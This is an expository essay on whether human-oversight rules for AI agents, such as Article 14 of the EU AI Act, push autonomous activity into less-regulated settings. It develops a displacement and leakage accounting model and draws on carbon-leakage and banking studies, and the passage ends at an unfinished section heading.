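# Regulatory arbitrage and AI agents: how far oversight rules push autonomy into less-regulated settings

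## What displacement means and who says it will happen

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it, without changing its substance much. The term now appears in arguments about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of actions and carry them out with tools, for example by sending messages, running code or making payments. Legislators have begun to write rules that, where they apply, require a person to approve, monitor or be able to stop what an AI system does.

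A law might require a person to approve every payment an agent makes. A wholesaler whose agent pays 400 supplier invoices a day, without anyone checking each one, would then have three options. It could comply by having someone approve the invoices, go back to paying by hand, or continue as before in a place or form the law does not reach, for instance by having a subsidiary abroad run the agent. Unsupervised payments would end in the first two cases but continue in the third, although a regulator who counts only domestic payments would still record a success.

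### Agents, autonomy and oversight

An ordinary chatbot produces an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent acts. Told to pay whatever is due this week, the wholesaler's agent opens the inbox, reads the invoices, matches them against orders, logs in to the bank and sends the money, choosing each step in the light of the last. How much autonomy it has is a matter of degree, and the simplest way to describe the degree is by what remains for the person to do:

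1. The agent prepares each payment and a person releases it.
2. The agent pays small routine invoices alone and asks about the rest.
3. The agent pays everything while a person watches and can halt it.
4. The agent pays everything, and someone looks at the accounts at the end of the month, or nobody does.

The same software can run at all four levels. Often only a setting differs between them, so outsiders can't easily check which level is in use.

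An oversight rule legally requires that a person approve, monitor or be able to stop what an agent does. Approval takes someone's time at every action, while a stop button demands little until someone needs it, so a firm has much more reason to escape an approval rule.

The best-known example is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what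 a machine produces, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The extent of these oversight measures depends on the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy".

Article 14 generally does not require approval before a system acts. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this requirement may not apply to police and border authorities. An agent at level 3 could therefore satisfy Article 14. The wholesaler's imaginary payments law is far stricter, so an estimate of how much activity one law would displace is a poor guide to how much the other would.

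Article 14's duties do not bind anyone yet either. For the listed high-risk uses, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. Systems already on the market at those dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As of December 2026, any firm that has moved away from Article 14 has therefore done so in anticipation, and any statement about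 what the article displaces is a forecast.

The AI Act covers AI systems in general, including agents. On 22 January 2026, Singapore's media and technology authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists as reputedly the first governance template specific to agents.

### Displacement and its neighbours

Displacement occurs when activity restricted by a rule reappears outside the rule's reach. It can result from arbitrage, in which a firm arranges its activity to come under a lighter rule, but it can also happen without it. Suppose a software vendor withdraws its payment agent because a required approval screen is too much trouble, and a foreign competitor outside the law's reach picks up the customers. Unsupervised payments have then moved to the competitor, although the vendor did nothing to come under a lighter rule.

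Displacement is different from breaking the law. If the wholesaler stays within the law's reach and ignores it, or forges the approvals, regulators can respond with inspections and fines. Displaced activity is lawful where it now takes place, and more inspectors at home will not find it. Some cases are harder to classify. If the law covers only payments above €1,000, an agent might split a €3,000 invoice into four. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies such manoeuvres around the AI Act, which it calls "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. Anyone estimating displacement has to decide whether to count these cases and say so, because they can change the total.

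Displacement also excludes ordinary product choices. A company may run an agent on its own servers to keep its prices secret, and may have done so for years before the law. That agent is not displaced, because the rule did not cause the company's choice. An activity is displaced only if it would be somewhere else without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, which is the main reason displacement is hard to measure. A wholesaler that replaces its agent with fixed standing orders has not displaced anything either, because it has changed the activity rather than moved it.

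Activity can leave a rule's reach by four routes, or exits:

- **Another jurisdiction.** The wholesaler has the agent run from a country or state without the rule, if the rule does not follow it there (the AI Act reaches some way abroad).
- **An exempt category or small firm.** The payments go through a sector, a type of system or a size of company that the rule leaves out.
- **Internal use.** A company that develops its own agent uses it only within the organisation, beyond a rule written for products on the market.
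- **Self-hosting.** The user runs the agent on hardware the user controls, perhaps with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so that no provider stands in between to insist on an approval step.

Arbitrage is possible even under a single law if authorities apply it differently. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will shop around among the EU's national "sandboxes", schemes in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

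### The warning

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is the industry statement most directly relevant to this subject. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, listed among China's strategic advantages its "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage" created by individual American states' AI laws. Lehane argued that states can enforce these laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so American companies bear the burden and Chinese companies gain an advantage. Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and asked for federal relief from such laws for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government.

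In this argument, activity shrinks where the rule applies and grows elsewhere because customers change supplier, as with the withdrawn payment agent, and no company relocates. OpenAI, by contrast, claimed that companies and people will move. In its response to a British consultation, *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), it predicted that investment in AI infrastructure "will flow to jurisdictions with regulatory environments that encourage AI development", and that researchers would follow.

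But the copyright rule at issue there was whether owners could opt their works out of AI training. Building a data centre for training commits a company to spending billions of pounds over years. An invoice agent is much cheaper to move, since the company may only have to choose a server from a menu, although the wholesaler's bank, suppliers and staff stay where they are. According to the same document, OpenAI opened its first international office in the UK in 2023 partly for access to British research and engineering talent, so law was at most one consideration among several.

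Both submissions asked for lighter rules, which is a reason to treat their predictions as advocacy until data support them. The big American AI companies also wanted different things from the White House, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025).

People with less at stake commercially make a similar point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence on advanced AI with guidance from more than 100 experts. It lists regulatory arbitrage (firms relocating to avoid stricter rules) among the problems that are harder to solve without international coordination, but does not estimate the size of the problem. It also notes that coordination has costs. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), likewise writes that developers who find safety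 audits too burdensome "might" move to laxer jurisdictions, and gives no figures. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also expects uneven rules to create havens, but argues that a fairly modest remedy, a common baseline in the United States, the EU and one more major jurisdiction, would do much to deter arbitrage.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes the strongest claim, that companies routinely adapt to rules. According to Paz, they split up or relabel systems to stay under a threshold, shift functions across organisational or national borders, and pass risk to their users. Harm then moves from regulated to unregulated domains and from visible to opaque actors. This list of mechanisms is useful and covers more ways to avoid a rule than the industry letters do. But Paz measures none of them, so the paper can't show whether a draft rule would displace 5% of the activity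 or 60%, which legislators need to know.

### The reply

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the broader belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. That belief rests partly on the assumption that oversight slows developers down enough to matter, and Abiri treats the arbitrage warning as an example of that assumption. Abiri reads OpenAI's letter to the White House as predicting that development will move to places with minimal oversight. Lehane made the narrower claim about Chinese competitors, so on this point Abiri is partly answering a claim Lehane did not make.

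Abiri's main factual answer is that China, the supposed haven, regulates AI too. It has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, with security assessments and algorithm filings. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed the assessment.

That is a fair answer to anyone who describes China as lawless, but a weaker one about agents. Abiri also reports that Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, and that the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang sees China's leniency as a deliberate short-term advantage for its firms. The remaining rules deal largely with content and, according to a Reuters report Abiri cites, apply only to products for the public. Displacement depends on whether the other jurisdiction restricts the same conduct, and a country can be strict about what a chatbot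 tells citizens while still letting a company's agent pay bills unsupervised.

Critics blame regulation for Europe's technology sector lagging behind America's. Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who puts more weight on fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Abiri also cites a survey from the other side of the debate, in which 43% of British founders told the network Tech Nation that they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The role of regulation is unclear there too, because Tech Nation's own evidence points to shortages of talent and growth capital. Founders who consider moving may also never do so.

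Abiri also argues that good rules can attract business, and cites the British financial regulator's sandbox, whose participants raised 15% more funding. I would not rely on this example for oversight rules, because firms apply to join a sandbox, while an approval duty is compulsory.

Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do real damage, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. By Abiri's figures, it raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering mortgage products or credit lines entirely. Their customers presumably still wanted to borrow. Studying displacement would mean finding out who lent to them instead, which isn't necessary for an argument about national competitiveness.

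Both camps, apart from Paz, argue mostly about movement between countries, but three of the four exits don't involve crossing a border. Even if Abiri is right that hardly any companies will move abroad, an approval rule could still displace a great deal of activity into exempt firms, internal systems and self-hosted agents.

### What would settle it

Suppose one American state adopts the payments law and a similar neighbouring state does not. If the warning is right, unsupervised payments will fall in the first state, and payments made for the same customers outside the law's reach will rise more than they do for customers in the neighbouring state. If Abiri is right, firms will instead add the approval step, and payments outside the law's reach will grow no faster than they do for the neighbouring state's customers. Firms might also stop using agents for payments. That would be a drawback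 of the rule, possibly a large one, but it would not be displacement.

Market shares by supplier would test Lehane's version of the warning, while testing the relocation version would require data on where companies register, hire and run their servers. Announcements that a company might leave, or is happy to stay, should count for little compared with either kind of data.

*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) sets up a similar test in another field. In July 2017, American securities regulators signalled that they would enforce securities law against some initial coin offerings, which raise money for a project by selling digital tokens online. Europe made no matching change at the time. A jump in European token sales just after that date would suggest that American enforcement had pushed them there, although other explanations are possible. Token sales were easy to move, as agents are.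 But their buyers could be anywhere, while the wholesaler's agent has to pay particular suppliers from a particular bank account. So even a clear result for tokens would probably overstate how readily such an agent moves abroad.

A similar test of Article 14 requires regulators to count the high-risk systems running without effective oversight before its duties begin on 2 December 2027.

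## How to measure displacement

Suppose regulators' count of unsupervised systems later falls by 90%. To judge the rule, they need to know how much of the activity no longer counted is now supervised, how much has stopped and how much continues outside their reach. They also need to estimate the risk in each part.

### The accounting

Take all the unsupervised agent activity that a rule covers, measured as it would have been without the rule. Call the share that complies c, the share that stops s, and the share that continues outside the rule's reach d, the displaced share. Together they account for everything:

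c + s + d = 1

Under the imaginary payments law, c stands for the payments that an agent prepares and a person now approves, s for the payments that go back to clerks, and d for the payments that agents still make unchecked, through a foreign subsidiary or some other route the law doesn't cover.

Next comes the risk. Let r0 be the expected harm per unit before the rule, for instance the euros lost to fraud and error per 1,000 payments. Let r1 be the harm per unit under the rule, and r2 the harm per unit outside it. Activity that stops carries no risk, so the rule lowers total risk if

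c·r1 + d·r2 < r0

Clerks also pay false invoices, so each r is more exactly the risk beyond that of doing the job by hand.

The condition is easiest to interpret when nothing stops. Then c = 1 − d, and the condition becomes (1 − d)·r1 + d·r2 < r0, or d·(r2 − r1) < r0 − r1. If activity outside the rule is riskier than supervised activity, dividing by r2 − r1 gives the break-even share:

d = (r0 − r1)/(r2 − r1)

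The break-even share is the risk that supervision removes from each unit of activity that complies, divided by the extra risk of a unit that is outside the rule instead of complying. With made-up risks of 10 before the rule, 4 under it and 16 outside it, the break-even share is (10 − 4)/(16 − 4), or one half, so the rule does more harm than good only if over half the activity leaves.

If activity is as risky after it moves as it was before, r2 equals r0 and the fraction equals one. Displacement then makes the rule less useful but can't make it worse than having no rule, which would require r2 to be greater than r0. Paz asserts, again without figures, that harm sometimes becomes more intense where it reappears.

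The quality of supervision matters as much. If people approve payments without reading them, r1 might be 9 instead of 4, which would lower the break-even share from 50% to 14%.

The condition is easier to meet if some of the activity stops. In the first example, if a fifth of it stops, the break-even share rises from 50% to about 57%. But the formula covers only risk, so it leaves out what people lose by giving up a useful agent.

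### The displaced share and the leakage rate

Most banking studies report a different number, the leakage rate L, which is the increase in activity outside a rule divided by the decrease inside it. In the terms above,

L = d/(s + d)

Activity that complies drops out, because it is still inside. Suppose that 70 of 100 units comply and a third of the remaining 30 reappear outside. The leakage rate is 10/30, or 33%, while the displaced share is 10%. The same leakage rate can go with very different displaced shares, and a high rate with a small share:

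| Comply | Stop | Continue outside | Leakage rate (L) | Displaced share (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 33% | 10% |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 33% | 30% |
| 95 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 4% |

The formula d = L·(1 − c) converts one measure into the other. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) puts leakage from British bank rules at about a third of the lending that regulated banks cut, not a third of all lending.

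Since d can never exceed L, mistaking the leakage rate for the displaced share exaggerates displacement, sometimes enough to make people reject a good rule. In the first row of the table, with risks of 10 before the rule, 4 under it and 30 outside it, total risk falls from 10 to 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.8. Using the leakage rate of 33% instead of the displaced share of 10% makes total risk appear to rise to 12.7.

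Researchers also have to decide what to count. The table counts all agent payments, supervised or not. A regulator who counted only unsupervised payments would record a fall of 100 where the rule applies, not 30, and the rise of 10 elsewhere would give a leakage rate of 10%.

### Carbon leakage

This ratio is best established in climate policy, where it is called carbon leakage. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) estimated the rate for 38 countries, using changes in energy prices as a stand-in for carbon prices. The average was 25%, so a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes can expect emissions abroad to rise by 25 tonnes.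 Leakage was generally higher from small, open economies, with a rate of 44% for Luxembourg and 7% for the United States.

Misch and Wingender criticise earlier work for measuring only what happened to trade. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall in emissions at home, so both have to be measured. A small rise abroad can still mean a high leakage rate if emissions at home hardly fell.

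Climate economists have one great advantage. They count tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. A leakage rate above 100% therefore means that the policy raised global emissions. The equivalent for agents is a leakage rate measured in harm:

d·r2/(r0 − c·r1)

This figure is below 100% if and only if the rule lowers total risk. Counting payments or systems is not enough to calculate it, because an unchecked payment may be much more dangerous in one place than in another. Somebody has to estimate the risks separately.

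Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies, whose estimates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Rates tended to be lower where a scheme covered more of the world's emissions. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu) used trade data for 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors to calculate a median of about 3% and a mean of 14%, which suggests that a few sectors leak heavily while most hardly leak at all.

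A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme fall too. Chen and colleagues cite trading schemes in Tokyo and Saitama, where regulated companies also cut emissions at plants the schemes did not cover. Something similar could happen with agents if a vendor builds an approval screen for one market and ships it to every customer. None of these percentages applies to agents, though, because moving a steelworks has little in common with moving software.

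### Finding out what the rule caused

To estimate the displaced share, researchers have to infer what would have happened without the rule. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose agents make 1,000 unchecked payments a day in each of two states. One state adopts an approval law and its count falls to 500, while the other's rises to 1,100 because agent use is growing everywhere. The first state would presumably have reached 1,100 as well, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 600 unchecked payments a day.

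An AI case shows what the method can miss. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. (Broader measures of their output showed no significant change, and neither did programmers without an affiliation.)

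Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT during the ban, though those data alone might suggest that they soon learned to do without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and at use of the anonymity software Tor. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries that resembled Italy before the ban, and found that interest in bypass tools rose significantly. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban cut Italian programmers' productivity by 8.7%, but warns that hidden use of this kind weakens such estimates. This is because the group treated as having lost access includes people who kept it.

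Displacement causes another problem, because the activity may move into the comparison group. If 50 of the second state's extra payments came from the first, the underlying growth was only 50 and the law's true effect was a fall of 550, not 600. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that this bias always has the opposite sign to the spillover. Butts's example is an American programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Researchers who compared those neighbourhoods with distant ones found that poverty fell significantly, while others who compared them with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the benefits spread to the nearby neighbourhoods.

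Butts's remedy is to put places near enough to be affected in a separate category and compare only with places further away. Distance can be geographical or based on other links, such as supply chains. That helps with agents, since work can move to a data centre on another continent as easily as to the next state. But the remedy requires some places to be free of spillovers, so if displaced agents scatter across the world, no clean comparison group remains. Synthetic controls can do even worse, according to *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), because the method may put the most weight on the places that received the spillover.

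A law that applies everywhere at once leaves no untreated region for comparison. Researchers can instead compare markets where the rule constrains firms heavily with markets where it hardly matters, as Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) did for American mortgages in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*. For an approval law, the exposed industries would be those where agents already paid most invoices unchecked. Researchers would have to measure that share before the law took effect. The method measures only the difference between the two kinds of market, so it misses displacement that happens equally in both.

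Researchers can attempt the whole reconstruction with a structural model. They write equations for how firms choose among their options, fit the equations to observed choices, and recalculate the choices with the rule removed. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) models how a country's carbon price changes the probability that a firm will put new capacity there. A model that included complying, stopping and leaving could produce d directly, even for a rule not yet in force, such as Article 14. But the result depends on the equations. In Chen and colleagues' review, models that let prices adjust across the whole economy gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models.

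### Where estimates go wrong

The crudest mistake is to count announcements, such as the company warnings Abiri collects, as moves. Moves that happen only on paper are harder to spot. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* assigns each token sale to the country where the issuer is registered, if that is known, so a project counts as European if it has a new Swiss company, even if all its programmers are still in California. If the law applies by place of registration, the project has left its reach, but an estimate of lost jobs based on this count would be badly wrong.

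A similar mistake is to calculate leakage from percentage changes that have different bases. More than 20 American states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found that three months after such laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, and searches for a large site that did not were up 48.1%. Leakage would be 94%, the second figure divided by the first, only if both sites had started with the same number of searches. If the first had started with 1,000 searches and the second with 400, the loss would be 510, the gain 192, and the leakage rate 38%. Aiyar and colleagues had to correct for the same problem, because the unregulated lenders in their study were much smaller than the regulated ones.

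Growth in places a rule doesn't cover is also easy to mistake for an effect of the rule. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* reports that Europe gained about 14 token sales a month relative to other regions after the American announcement of July 2017. The comparison adjusts for the worldwide boom of those years, but only by subtracting the same number of sales from every region. If Europe already had more sales than most regions, a boom that doubled sales everywhere would have given it a relative gain without any migration. The paper therefore does not claim that American enforcement caused the shift.

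Even a sound causal estimate can measure something other than d or L. Buchak and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of the growth of shadow banks (lenders that do a bank's work without being regulated as banks) to regulation, and roughly 30% to technology. The 60% is a share of the shadow banks' growth, and it could be the same whether regulated banks had lost a twentieth of their business or half of it.

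Studies of existing firms miss the firms that a rule kept from starting in the place it covers. In Chen and colleagues' review, the after-the-fact studies found no significant leakage through trade in goods but a clear effect on investment, as companies kept their old plants and put new ones elsewhere. This matters more for agents than for cement, because most of the agents that a law will eventually cover do not exist when it passes. A start-up that launches abroad because of the law never appears in a count of departures. The shares therefore have to be measured against the activity that would have existed without the rule, not against a count on the day it begins.

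Firms may also shift autonomy into less-regulated settings before a rule starts. Difference-in-differences normally requires that nobody reacts that early, and the postponement of Article 14 gives companies more time to rearrange their systems. If regulators first count in November 2027, they could miss shifts that have already happened, so they should start counting sooner.

The last mistake is to use a single r2 for every exit. Chen and colleagues describe how carbon rules can shift production to either cleaner or dirtier producers. When north-eastern American states capped emissions from power plants, utilities bought more electricity from neighbouring states' gas-fired plants, which emit less carbon than coal plants. But schemes that exempt small emitters can push production towards dirtier firms. Similarly, an agent that a bank runs internally, with logs and a security team, probably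 poses less risk than the same agent on a hobbyist's computer.

Ignoring differences in risk between the places activity moves to can make a worse rule look better. Suppose, with the same made-up risks of 10 before the rule and 4 under it, that 80% of activity complies, 15% moves inside companies at a risk of 8, and 5% moves to self-hosted agents at a risk of 40. Total risk is 3.2 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 6.4. Legislators then extend the rule to activity inside companies. Two-thirds of that activity complies and the rest moves to self-hosted agents. The displaced share halves, from 20% to 10%, but total risk rises to 7.6.

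## What financial regulation shows

Displacement is easier to measure in finance than in most fields because firms that a rule covers and firms that it doesn't often report their business to the same authority. Like the work of AI agents, a loan or a share trade is worth much the same to the customer whoever provides it, so activity can move easily.

### British capital requirements

A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, that the bank must fund with shareholders' money instead of deposits and other debt. Shareholders' money is expensive to raise, so a bank whose requirement goes up may lend less.

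In the 1990s and 2000s, most countries applied the same minimum capital requirement of 8% to all their banks. Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum for each bank, from 8% to 23%, and changed it from time to time. Aiyar and colleagues used these changes to study 104 regulated banks from 1998 to 2007. Their results could have been biased if the regulator had raised requirements for banks in trouble, because those banks would have cut lending anyway. But the regulator's reviews dealt mainly with organisation, systems and reporting, and a rise in a bank's bad loans did not predict a rise in its requirement. The economists also controlled for changes in loan demand, using employment in the 14 sectors to which the banks lent.

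When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over four quarters. The banks met the higher requirement by cutting loans, with no measurable increase in capital.

The leak came from the British branches of foreign banks. A foreign bank can also operate in Britain through a subsidiary, which is a separate company and had to meet the British capital requirements. A branch is legally part of its parent, so it followed the rules of its home country, typically a standard 8% requirement. Aiyar and colleagues compared each of the 173 branches in their sample with a group of British-regulated banks that lent to the same sectors. They isolated the part of the group's lending that moved with its capital requirements, so that a general boom or slump would not distort the result. For every 1% that the regulated banks cut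 their lending in response to these requirements, the branches increased theirs by about 3%.

That sounds like more than full replacement, but the branches were small. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion and the average branch £0.63 billion. Allowing for the numbers of each, the leakage rate is

3 × (0.63/9.5) × (173/104) ≈ 0.33

Aiyar and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since it leaves out loans made directly from abroad and money that companies raised on financial markets. They found no sign that other regulated banks stepped in when one bank's requirement rose. They attribute this to the branches' lower requirements, which let them step in more cheaply.

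If a one-point rise in capital requirements cuts regulated lending by 6%, and a third of that cut reappears as lending by branches the requirement doesn't cover, then lending equal to 2% of the original regulated total has moved. A regulator who wanted safer banks could accept this, but one who wanted to cool a credit boom would lose a third of the effect.

### Sister branches and rival branches

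A banking group that owned both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain could lend from the branch instead of the subsidiary, or an unrelated branch could win the customer. Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) separated these effects in *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, a companion study of the same period, by matching branches with their parent companies. Of the branches they studied, 21 had a regulated sister company in Britain and 96 did not.

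When a subsidiary's requirement rose by one percentage point, its sister branch's lending grew by about 35% over four quarters. The branches again started from a low base, with average lending of £1.2 billion against £8.8 billion for the subsidiaries. After allowing for differences in size, the economists found that branches responded about twice as strongly to a sister's requirement as to similar changes at unrelated banks. They suggest this is because the group wants to keep its customer, can transfer a loan between two of its own balance sheets at little cost, and learns of the new requirement early, since the regulator did not publish these figures.

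Even so, transfers between sisters made up less than a third of the leakage. The companion study puts total leakage at 43% of the initial cut in lending, with 13 points from branches taking over lending from their sister subsidiaries and 30 from branches competing with unrelated banks. Each branch reacted less to an unrelated bank than to a sister, but far more branches could compete with unrelated banks. Forbidding groups to own both a branch and a subsidiary would therefore leave most of the leakage in place. The total is less precise than it looks, because the calculation treats some coefficients as responses to a one-point rise, although the economists had rescaled them for comparison.

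The sister branches expanded when a subsidiary's requirement rose but did not shrink significantly when it fell, so lending that had moved to them might stay there even after the regulator lowered the requirement. This pattern was no longer robust when the economists divided the data more finely. If it holds for agents, a company that moves its payment agent abroad to avoid an approval law may leave it there after the law is repealed.

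Aiyar and colleagues found no evidence that companies in sectors whose banks faced higher requirements replaced bank loans by selling bonds or shares. Banks set detailed conditions for each borrower and monitor how it is doing, which bond investors are not set up to do. But large American companies did turn to bonds in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when banks everywhere were cutting back at once. An alternative that few use in normal times may become important when the usual option is unavailable, so a regulator cannot rule it out on past data alone.

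### American mortgages

In the United States, shadow banks raised their share of new mortgages from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that helps people with weaker credit, their share reached 75%. To estimate how much of this growth was due to regulation, Buchak and colleagues compared counties whose banks were more or less exposed to four changes that followed the financial crisis.

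New rules required banks to hold more capital, which left less room for mortgages on their books. Regulators also tightened the treatment of mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' instalments for a fee), which banks had been counting towards their capital. Lawsuits over lenders' conduct before and during the crisis fell almost entirely on banks. The government also closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, widely considered a lax regulator, and moved its banks to stricter agencies.

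The table shows how the economists measured a county's exposure to each change. They weighted each bank by its share of the county's mortgages in 2008. The last column gives the extra rise in shadow banks' market share from 2008 to 2015 in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher.

| Change | Measure of the county's exposure | Extra rise in shadow banks' share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital requirements | Increase in its banks' capital ratios, 2008–2015 | 3.4 points |
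| Servicing rights | Size of these rights relative to its banks' capital in 2008 | 1.9 points |
| Lawsuits | Settlements that its banks paid | 2.0 points |
| Closure of the lax regulator | Share of its 2008 mortgages from lenders under that regulator | 1.2 points |

Buchak and colleagues estimated each effect separately, and the same banks often faced several of these pressures, so the four figures should not be added up. The timing supports a causal reading. Shadow banks' share jumped in 2011 in the counties most exposed to the closure, which happened that year, and in 2013 in those most exposed to the rule on servicing rights, which regulators finalised that year. Shadow banks also lent more in exposed counties, so their share did not rise only because banks withdrew.

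Comparisons between counties miss effects that were the same in every county, so Buchak and colleagues used a structural model to estimate the national total. In the model, borrowers choose among banks, conventional shadow banks and online lenders based on interest rates and service quality, and regulation sometimes stops a bank from making a loan it would otherwise have made. The economists set the strength of this obstacle for each year so that the model matched observed market shares and interest rates.

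They then simulated 2008 to 2015 again with only one of the two changes at a time. When regulation tightened but online lending did not improve, the shadow banks' share grew by 12 percentage points, about 60% of the actual 20-point rise. When online lending improved but regulation stayed the same, their share grew by 6 points, or 30%. The model does not explain the remaining 2 points.

The 60% estimate depends on how the model separates regulation from other causes. Buchak and colleagues assume that the gap in service between banks and conventional shadow banks stayed constant, and they attribute to regulation any loss of bank business that interest rates do not explain. If banks had chosen to become more cautious after their losses, the model would count that as regulation too. The timing does support their interpretation, because the estimated burden on banks grows mainly after 2011, when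 the new rules were coming in.

Banks made about 70% of mortgages at the start, so with a loss of 12 percentage points, the displaced share is roughly 17% of the business they would otherwise have kept. The model cannot be used to estimate a leakage rate, because every borrower in it gets a mortgage from some lender. Any lending that banks lose therefore goes to other lenders, and leakage is 100% by assumption.

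A regulator watching prices would have had little warning of the shift. Conventional shadow banks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks for similar loans, and online lenders charged about 0.13 points more. Some customers moved because they could no longer get the loan from a bank, and others apparently paid extra for convenience. Similarly, a regulator who looks only for cheaper services could miss displaced AI agents.

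The displaced loans were not obviously riskier either. Among comparable mortgages, those from shadow banks defaulted only about 0.02 percentage points more often. Buchak and colleagues decline to call the shift harmful, partly because shadow banks do not fund themselves with government-guaranteed deposits. In the break-even formula, the risk outside the rule (r2) may have been no higher than the risk before it (r0).

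That result is unlikely to carry over to agents. The default figures cover loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from both banks and shadow banks and set conditions for what they buy. Lenders that moved outside bank regulation still had to meet those conditions, but an agent that moves outside an oversight rule may not have to meet any.

### Why the size of the unregulated sector is a poor measure

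Figures on how much business takes place outside a rule are far easier to find than estimates of how much of it the rule moved there. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 governments, reported in 2025 that nonbanks held 51% of global financial assets. That share does not measure how much business bank regulation displaced, because the Board's category includes pension funds, insurers and investment funds, which would exist without any bank regulation and mostly do different work from banks.

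Even in a narrower category, the share of activity in less-regulated settings doesn't measure how much of it regulation pushed there. Shadow banks made half of American mortgages in 2015, but they had made 30% before most of the new rules existed, and Buchak and colleagues attribute only 12 percentage points of the later growth to regulation. Treating the full 50% as the effect of regulation would overstate that effect by 38 points. Similarly, a survey finding that half of all AI agents run without supervision would not show how many do so because of oversight rules.

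### Rules on the lender and rules on the loan

Some financial rules are much harder to escape than capital requirements. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2016), in *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, used a database of regulators' actions to test whether borrowers turn to foreign banks when their country tightens its rules. Foreign banks lent more to a country's companies and households after it tightened capital rules, but not after it tightened lending standards, for example by capping mortgages at a share of the home's value. Evidence on reserve requirements, which oblige banks to keep part of their deposits in reserve, was mixed.

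This is because the rules cover different things. A capital requirement applies to a bank, and a foreign bank may have a different regulator that sets a lower requirement. A cap on mortgages applies to the loan whichever bank makes it, so a borrower can't avoid the cap by going to a foreign bank.

But the form of the rule may explain only part of the difference. Lenders need local knowledge to judge most borrowers, and Aiyar and colleagues expect lending from abroad to replace local loans mainly for very large firms. Foreign banks might therefore have made few extra mortgages even if the caps had not applied to them. Taxes on share trading allow a closer comparison, because a share is the same wherever it is traded.

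### Sweden's tax on share trading

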